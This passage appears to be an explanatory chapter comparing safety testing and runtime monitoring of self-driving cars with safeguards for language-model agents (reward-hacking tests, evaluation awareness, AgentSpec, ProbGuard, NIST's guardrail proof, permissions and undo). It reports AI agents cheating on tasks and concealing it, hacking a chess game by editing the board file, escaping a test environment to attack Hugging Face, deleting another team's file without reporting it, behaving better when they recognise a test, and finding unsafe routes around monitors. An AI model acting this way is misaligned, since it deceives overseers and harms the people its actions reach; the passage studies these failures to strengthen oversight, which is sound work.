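In driving, anyone can recompute a margin of 0.8 m from the recorded positions. A red-teaming score, however, is usually another model's judgement, so Goodhart's law applies to it, as it does to a harm classifier. Tests for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies a task's checks while violating its intent, have the same problem. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and model judges can be unreliable at spotting reward hacking.

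Asking a model about its failures is no substitute for searching for them. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. All five cheated, and most did not acknowledge it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Efroni's solution is to plant known loopholes in coding and command-line tasks, so that software can detect whether an agent uses one. The verdict doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it is only yes or no, like the gear requirement, so it gives a search less guidance. Catching an agent that cheats in any other way still requires a judge.

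Cheating was also clear-cut in a chess experiment by the research group Palisade, which told models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

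Failures are often harder to reproduce in a language model than in a driving simulator. A falsification tool for driving returns a list of inputs, and an engineer can usually run them again and watch the same failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a hack in one run and an honest loss in the next. If a model cheats 36% of the time, five repeat runs will show no cheating about 11% of the time, and an engineer who stopped there could wrongly conclude that the failure was a fluke. The developer may also have replaced the model since the failure was found.

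Some failures aren't safe to reproduce as they happened because an agent test, unlike a simulated car crash, can reach real systems. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Investigators can rebuild such an event with fake targets, but that changes the agents' surroundings.

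Even a failure that recurs may be due more to the instructions than to the model. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a chess test whose stated purpose in the prompt was to measure "your ability". OpenAI's Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning. Astra did not use the engine in the next five runs, and lost.

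Five runs are few, but the difference is unlikely to be chance. Twenty out of twenty implies a true rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence, and zero out of five implies at most 45%. Hoang's result suggests that much of the cheating came from an ambiguous prompt, though it doesn't excuse the secrecy. Car testers face the same question when they decide whether a collision was avoidable, but they can answer it with the physics of braking and steering. For the chess prompt, someone has to judge what a reasonable reader would have understood.

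### What 10,000 clean trials prove

Random trials can support a number even when they find nothing. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer in 10,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^10,000.

At a failure rate of p = 0.0003, the chance of 10,000 trials without a failure is about 5%, and at any higher rate it is lower. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000. For n trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, because e^−3 is close to 0.05. The figure of three million failure-free miles for cars comes from the same rule.

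A bound of 3 failures in 10,000 uses allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses, and a popular assistant can reach a billion uses quickly. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure, or about 95 years on a single machine at one second per trial.

The bound is weaker if the judge misses some harmful answers. If it catches only half of them, 10,000 trials with no detected harm count as only 5,000, and the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. If it never recognises a certain kind of harm, the trials give no bound for that kind, however many are run.

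The trials must also be independent, which is doubtful for agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and the rate reached 94% when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The behavior also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

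In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In the extreme case, where either every agent in a network cheats or none does, testing 10,000 agents would give only 39 independent trials. Even if none of them cheated, the chance of cheating in the next network could be as high as 7%. Testing agents one at a time would give a tighter bound, but it would apply only to agents working alone.

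The 3/n rule doesn't apply to falsification or red-teaming either, because the optimiser picks each input in response to the last one instead of drawing it from normal use. The NNβ controller had no failures in 15,000 random simulations, which supports a bound of 1 in 5,000 for randomly drawn inputs. That bound may well be true even though FReaK finds a failure in about 31 simulations, because the bound covers how often random inputs cause failures, not how quickly a search can find one. The random figure is more relevant for a car among drivers who mean no harm, provided the random inputs resemble real traffic, but for a chatbot under attack, it matters more how quickly a determined person can find the failure.

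Attackers still find many failures. In a public contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded even once, so the 2.8% rate depends heavily on who took part and would be a poor estimate of the failure rate among ordinary users.

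### When the model recognises the test

All these figures apply to future use only if the test resembles that use. Simulated images differ from real ones, but engineers can measure the effect on a car by driving the same route in the simulator and on the road. A language model's test scenario may be recognizable as a test from details as small as a company with no history or an overly convenient opportunity to misbehave.

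By 2025, models were fairly good at telling tests from real use. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

Models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI models not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert actions by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested. The models took fewer covert actions when the researchers increased this awareness and more when they reduced it, so some of the improvement may appear only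 in tests. Both studies used models that are now old.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise. The testers would measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in use. If they ran 10,000 trials and saw no failures, only about 1,000 of those trials would tell them anything about behaviour in use, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. The testers can't make this correction without knowing how often the model recognised the test. Its written reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it did, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

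### Comparing models on the same tests

Testing is more reliable when it compares systems. Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

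| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The first row does not show that Astra will cheat in 0.8% of a company's tasks, because those tasks are not a random draw from these 25 scenarios. Hoang's result of 20 out of 20 runs shows how much one different scenario can change the figure. But every model faced the same scenarios, so the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is strong evidence that the models really differ on tasks like these. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank relative to Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain.

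Test recognition can distort even comparisons between models. Suppose two models would each cheat in 10% of real tasks but never cheat when they recognise a test. If one recognises 95% of the tests and the other 50%, they will cheat in 0.5% and 5% of the tests, a tenfold difference that doesn't exist in real tasks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which prevents models from memorising them but not from noticing that a scenario is artificial.

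A model's rank also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's on cheating, but they were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. So a buyer who wants an agent to read email from strangers might choose a different model from a buyer who wants one to tidy a shared drive.

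## Runtime monitors on cars and on language-model agents

No set of tests covers every situation a system will meet, so engineers also monitor cars on the road. A runtime monitor has to check only the current situation, which is easier than testing for every situation in advance. But detecting danger helps only if the car can still respond safely. For some driving situations, engineers can prove that the car will always have a safe response available.

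### The simplex architecture

The safety layer that enforces RSS follows the simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may contain unverified neural networks, drives most of the time and balances comfort and fuel use against safety. A much simpler baseline controller, which might only brake, comes with a safety proof. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when danger is near and switches back afterwards.

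The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still succeed. In the RSS example with two cars at 20 m/s, the required gap was 43 m. If the decision module waited until the gap was 20 m, the baseline controller could brake correctly and still hit the car in front.

Eberhart and colleagues proved that the architecture is safe almost whatever the advanced controller does. To do so, they showed that no collision occurs while the switching condition is true, and that the baseline controller's safety condition still holds at the instant the switching condition fails. From then on, the existing theorem about the baseline controller applies.

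Suppose the decision module switches when the gap is only 1 m longer than RSS requires. Cars move continuously, so this spare distance can't drop from 5 m to nothing without passing through 1 m, and at that point braking still works. This is true whether the distance is shrinking because of a neural network's mistake or even a deliberate attempt to crash, so the proof doesn't require any analysis of the advanced controller. It does require that the spare distance never jumps suddenly, so the team assumes that the controller can't skip a lane.

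A real computer checks the gap at intervals, and the RSS response time can cover the delay. If the computer checks ten times a second and the brakes take 0.3 s to respond, braking starts at most 0.4 s after the last check that found the gap safe. The 43 m gap already allows for the car accelerating as hard as it can for 0.5 s.

The team requires a larger margin for handing control back than for taking it over. For example, the baseline controller might take over at 1 m of spare distance and hand control back at 3 m. The car could still alternate between the two controllers forever, staying safe but never finishing its manoeuvre. To prevent this, the team can cap the number of switches, or use a timer that keeps the baseline controller running for a minimum period and blocks any return of control after a deadline.

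*Formal Verification of Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) contrasts its method of proving rules with monitors that verify each manoeuvre separately as the car drives. Such a monitor shows only that one manoeuvre is safe, whereas a proved rule covers every combination of positions and speeds that meets its condition.

### From traffic laws to rules for agents

The most direct transfer from cars to language-model agents comes from a group at Singapore Management University. Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun worked on two tools for driving and then on two for agents.

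The earliest, *LawBreaker* (2022), introduced a language for writing traffic laws as formulas based on signal temporal logic, and a method that generates tests to find different ways of breaking those laws. In simulation, the Apollo driving system broke 14 Chinese traffic laws during these tests, and 173 of the tests caused accidents.

*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) uses the same language to prevent violations. It sits between Apollo's path planner and the part that turns the plan into steering and braking. In one example, the plan would put the car 0.75 m past the stop line, still moving at 3.89 m/s, when the light turns red. REDriver computes a robustness value for the plan. If the value is too low, it adjusts the quantity, such as speed, that improves the value most with the least change to the plan.

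Repairing the plan is gentler than an emergency stop, and it can enforce rules that braking can't, such as using fog lights in fog. The method treats Apollo's planner as a black box, as the simplex proof does, and assumes accurate sensor data. Sun and colleagues found that it significantly improved compliance with little overhead, but they don't prove that a repaired plan will always exist.

### An AgentSpec rule in action

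Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, applied the idea to language-model agents. AgentSpec is a small language for rules, each with a trigger, a condition to check and an action to enforce. This rule covers bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Suppose a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The language model chooses the action "Transfer", with Bob as the recipient. AgentSpec intercepts the action before it runs. Because the action matches the trigger, AgentSpec runs `is_to_family_member`, an ordinary piece of code that might look Bob up in a list. The exclamation mark means "not", so if Bob is the user's son, the condition is false and the transfer goes ahead. If Bob is a new colleague, the condition is true, and AgentSpec pauses the agent until the user approves the transfer.

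Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or prompt the language model to reconsider. A rule is predictable and easy to audit, but it covers only the cases its author thought of. For example, this one would let the agent send the user's entire savings to the son.

### How well AgentSpec worked

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on agents that write code, a simulated household robot and Apollo.

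The coding agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The reported figure of over 90% is right if you exclude two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw in question. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. All the instructions were risky, so the test doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

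The household results look better. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto a list of suitable objects such as houseplants, prevented 96 hazards. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test collection, so this result provides little evidence about hazards nobody has described.

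In the driving tests, the rules prevented violations in every run of all eight scenarios. One rule makes the Apollo driving system adjust its following, yielding and overtaking distances when a vehicle is less than 10 m ahead. Passing these scenarios is much weaker evidence of safety than the RSS theorem.

Checking a rule took under 3 milliseconds, compared with average running times of about 10 seconds for the household agent and 25 seconds for the coding agent. Asking a person or a language model takes far longer. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 were less reliable, preventing violations in only five of the eight driving scenarios. One of its household rules banned all pouring.

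### Predicting trouble with ProbGuard

A rule that reacts only to the next action may act too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that starts cooking and then leaves to fetch a parcel. Turning on the stove is safe, and so is leaving the kitchen for a minute, but staying away too long is dangerous.

ProbGuard describes each situation by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than a set time. Each combination of answers is a state. The researchers run the agent many times and count how often it moves from one state to another. If it has left a state 184 times and moved to a particular next state 31 of those times, the estimated probability of that move is 31/184, or about 17%.

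Some possible moves may never appear in the recorded runs. To avoid treating them as impossible, ProbGuard adds one to the count of every move that the designers consider possible:

P(next state j | current state i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of recorded moves from i to any state, and kᵢ is the number of possible next states. If the robot has never gone from i to the unsafe state in 30 moves, and three next states are possible, the estimate is 1/33, or 3%.

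The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. It can estimate risk many steps ahead. Suppose that, when the stove is on and the robot is away, the robot returns with probability 80%, stays away with probability 15% and exceeds the time limit with probability 5%. The probability that it exceeds the limit before returning is

0.05 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.15² × 0.05 + … = 0.05 / 0.85 ≈ 5.9%.

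If the danger ended once the robot returned, the probability of staying safe would be 0.941. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ, so it would intervene at θ = 0.95 but not at θ = 0.9. It can stop the agent, or add a warning to the prompt and let the language model choose again.

### Early warnings and false alarms

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard in seven driving scenarios that ended in a violation. The table shows how many seconds before each violation ProbGuard gave a warning.

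| Scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, case A | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Red light, case B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Red light, case C | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, case A | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, case B | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms in safe driving | 0% | 75% | 100% |

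ProbGuard predicted every violation, but the setting that gave the longest warnings also raised an alarm every time the car drove safely. At the only setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. A car at 20 m/s needs 2.5 s to stop even if it brakes at 8 m/s². The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because they come from only six safe traffic situations.

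REDriver gave no warning in three of the scenarios at its least strict setting. At its strictest, however, it warned earlier than ProbGuard with θ = 0.3 in three scenarios and equally early in two. Without REDriver's false-alarm rates, it is hard to tell which is better.

The household test used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old.

| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
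| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest stop setting, at least 87% of tasks ended in neither harm nor success. Warning the model was safer than stopping it at θ = 0.5 and let it complete more tasks. But a warning leaves the decision to the unverified model, so the system is no longer a simplex architecture.

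The monitor takes about 100 milliseconds per check in driving. For the household agent, it takes under 50 milliseconds if it calculates the risks in advance and about 430 otherwise. Collecting enough past runs is a bigger burden. To be 95% confident that the estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one, the researchers would need 185 to 1,016 runs per driving model, but they used 30. For the household agent, a stronger guarantee that covers more kinds of requirement would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Even those guarantees assume that the yes-or-no questions capture everything relevant, so they would not reveal a missing question about a gas leak.

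### Where an agent differs from a car

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. They found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safe behaviour, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods. They found no system that gives a formal guarantee for a whole task.

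The simplex proof works because a car's spare distance shrinks gradually, but an agent's situation can change abruptly. For example, a single command can delete a database. A monitor for an agent therefore has to judge each action before it happens, which requires predicting the action's effects, and for many actions nobody has a model that can do this.

Stopping can also cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new server, and a rule stops it between shutting down the old server and starting the new one. The shop can't take orders until somebody finishes the job. Braking isn't always a good fallback for a car either, and one of the AgentSpec driving scenarios involves a car stuck in the fast lane behind an obstacle. But a few manoeuvres, such as braking and pulling over, work in most traffic, whereas the right way to abandon an agent's task depends on the task and how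 far the agent has got.

An agent that is blocked but not shut down may look for another way to finish its task. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that used software tools to carry out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax". The finding comes from a single study, and they gave their lowest certainty rating to seven of their nine main findings, each based on only one or two studies. The loss could therefore be much larger or smaller elsewhere, but the result shows why the share of blocked actions is a poor measure of safety. Capable models may also learn to evade monitors.

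Steps that are each harmless can add up to harm. For car-following, the current positions and speeds are enough to tell whether braking will work, regardless of how the cars got there, but for an agent, the history matters too. Reading a customer list may be fine, and so may posting on a public website, but an agent that does both can leak the list. Similarly, a rule that requires approval for transfers above £1,000 allows ten transfers of £900. A running total would catch them with very little extra computation, much as ProbGuard's timer catches the unattended stove, but somebody has to know in advance what to add up.

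Some conditions are hard for ordinary code to check. AgentSpec's examples include whether a command is destructive and whether a message contains sensitive information. Code can search for `rm`, a common command for deleting files, but would miss a program that empties a file instead of deleting it. It can look for a password but will probably miss a sentence like "She hasn't been in since the scan", which may reveal a colleague's illness.

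A second language model could judge such messages. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 emails a day, ten of which contain leaks, and the judge catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. It would catch nine or ten leaks a day and miss one about every two days. It would also raise about ten false alarms a day, so about half of its alarms would be wrong.

Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, proposes a more limited role for such models. They could help predict what will happen next, but formal methods would still be used to build the monitor and enforce its decisions, and the monitor would discard any prediction it couldn't verify. This keeps the model's mistakes out of enforcement but doesn't supply a formal definition of "sensitive".

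### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof about guardrails, the rules and filters that stop an AI from responding to forbidden requests. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts", which are prompts designed to get past them.

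The proof, by NIST scientist Vassilev (2025) in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It assumes that prompts can be any length, that computing power is unlimited, and that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt makes another forbidden prompt. The proof models guardrails as a "checker" that accepts only true statements that come with a proof it can verify.

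For a forbidden prompt x and a number n, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Suppose the checker could verify T for one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of T for some x, and then outputs that x. The program is the same for every n except for the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program takes about 10,020 bits. It outputs x although it is far shorter than n bits, so T is false for that x. But the checker accepts only true statements, so when n is large enough, it can't verify T for any forbidden prompt.

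Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow, because T is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. A filter may be unable to prove that no short program outputs a certain request for bomb-making instructions, but still recognise the request and block it. A filter that blocks every prompt is useless, but it is a counterexample, because no adversarial prompt gets past it even though T remains unprovable. To show that every *useful* filter can fail, the proof would also need an assumption about which prompts the filter must let through.

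A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, but its size is a practical obstacle.

NIST uses the result to argue that developers cannot finish securing a system before release. It recommends that red teams keep searching for new attacks, developers keep updating the guardrails, and organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

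This is good advice even without the theorem, because attackers keep finding prompts that work, as more than a thousand people did in Gray Swan's public contest. Attackers also study a filter and adapt to it, whereas a proved braking rule in a car remains valid because the laws of motion don't change in response to it.

### Permissions, approval and undoing mistakes

The NIST argument applies to systems that have to recognise a bad request. Permission limits avoid this problem, because an agent without access to the payment system can't send money whatever prompt it receives. The limit has to be outside the agent and work correctly, but ordinary software can enforce it. The drawback is that the agent can't make legitimate payments either.

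Human approval keeps more actions available, and in AgentSpec it takes one line of a rule. It works best when requests are rare and easy to judge. At 30 seconds each, 200 requests a day take an hour and forty minutes to answer, and people may start approving them without reading. A person can also be wrong, like the remote assistant in Austin who misjudged the school bus's signals.

The closest equivalent to brakes for an agent is a way to undo its actions. Suppose an agent edits files and, before each session, separate software saves a complete copy that the agent can't change. The safety condition is that the copy exists and is intact, and the fallback is to restore it. Engineers could prove that this works with the methods they already use for ordinary software, without examining the language model. As in the simplex architecture, the proof would hold whatever the unverified component,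 here the agent, did to the working files.

An agent could also do the whole task on a copy and apply the changes to the original only after a check. This helps with harm that builds up over many steps, because the monitor can compare the final result with the original instead of checking hundreds of steps one by one. A person would have to approve only once. This approach doesn't work when the agent must act on the outside world during the task, such as by negotiating with a supplier.

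Making an agent's actions reversible can conflict with its task. In one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. Moving the file to a holding folder for 30 days would have made the mistake harmless, but would not have freed any space during that time.

Some effects can't be reversed. An email system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that a person or a slower monitor can check them, but once a stranger has read a medical record, restoring a backup doesn't make it private again. For irreversible actions, the only dependable protection is to withhold permission or require approval beforehand.
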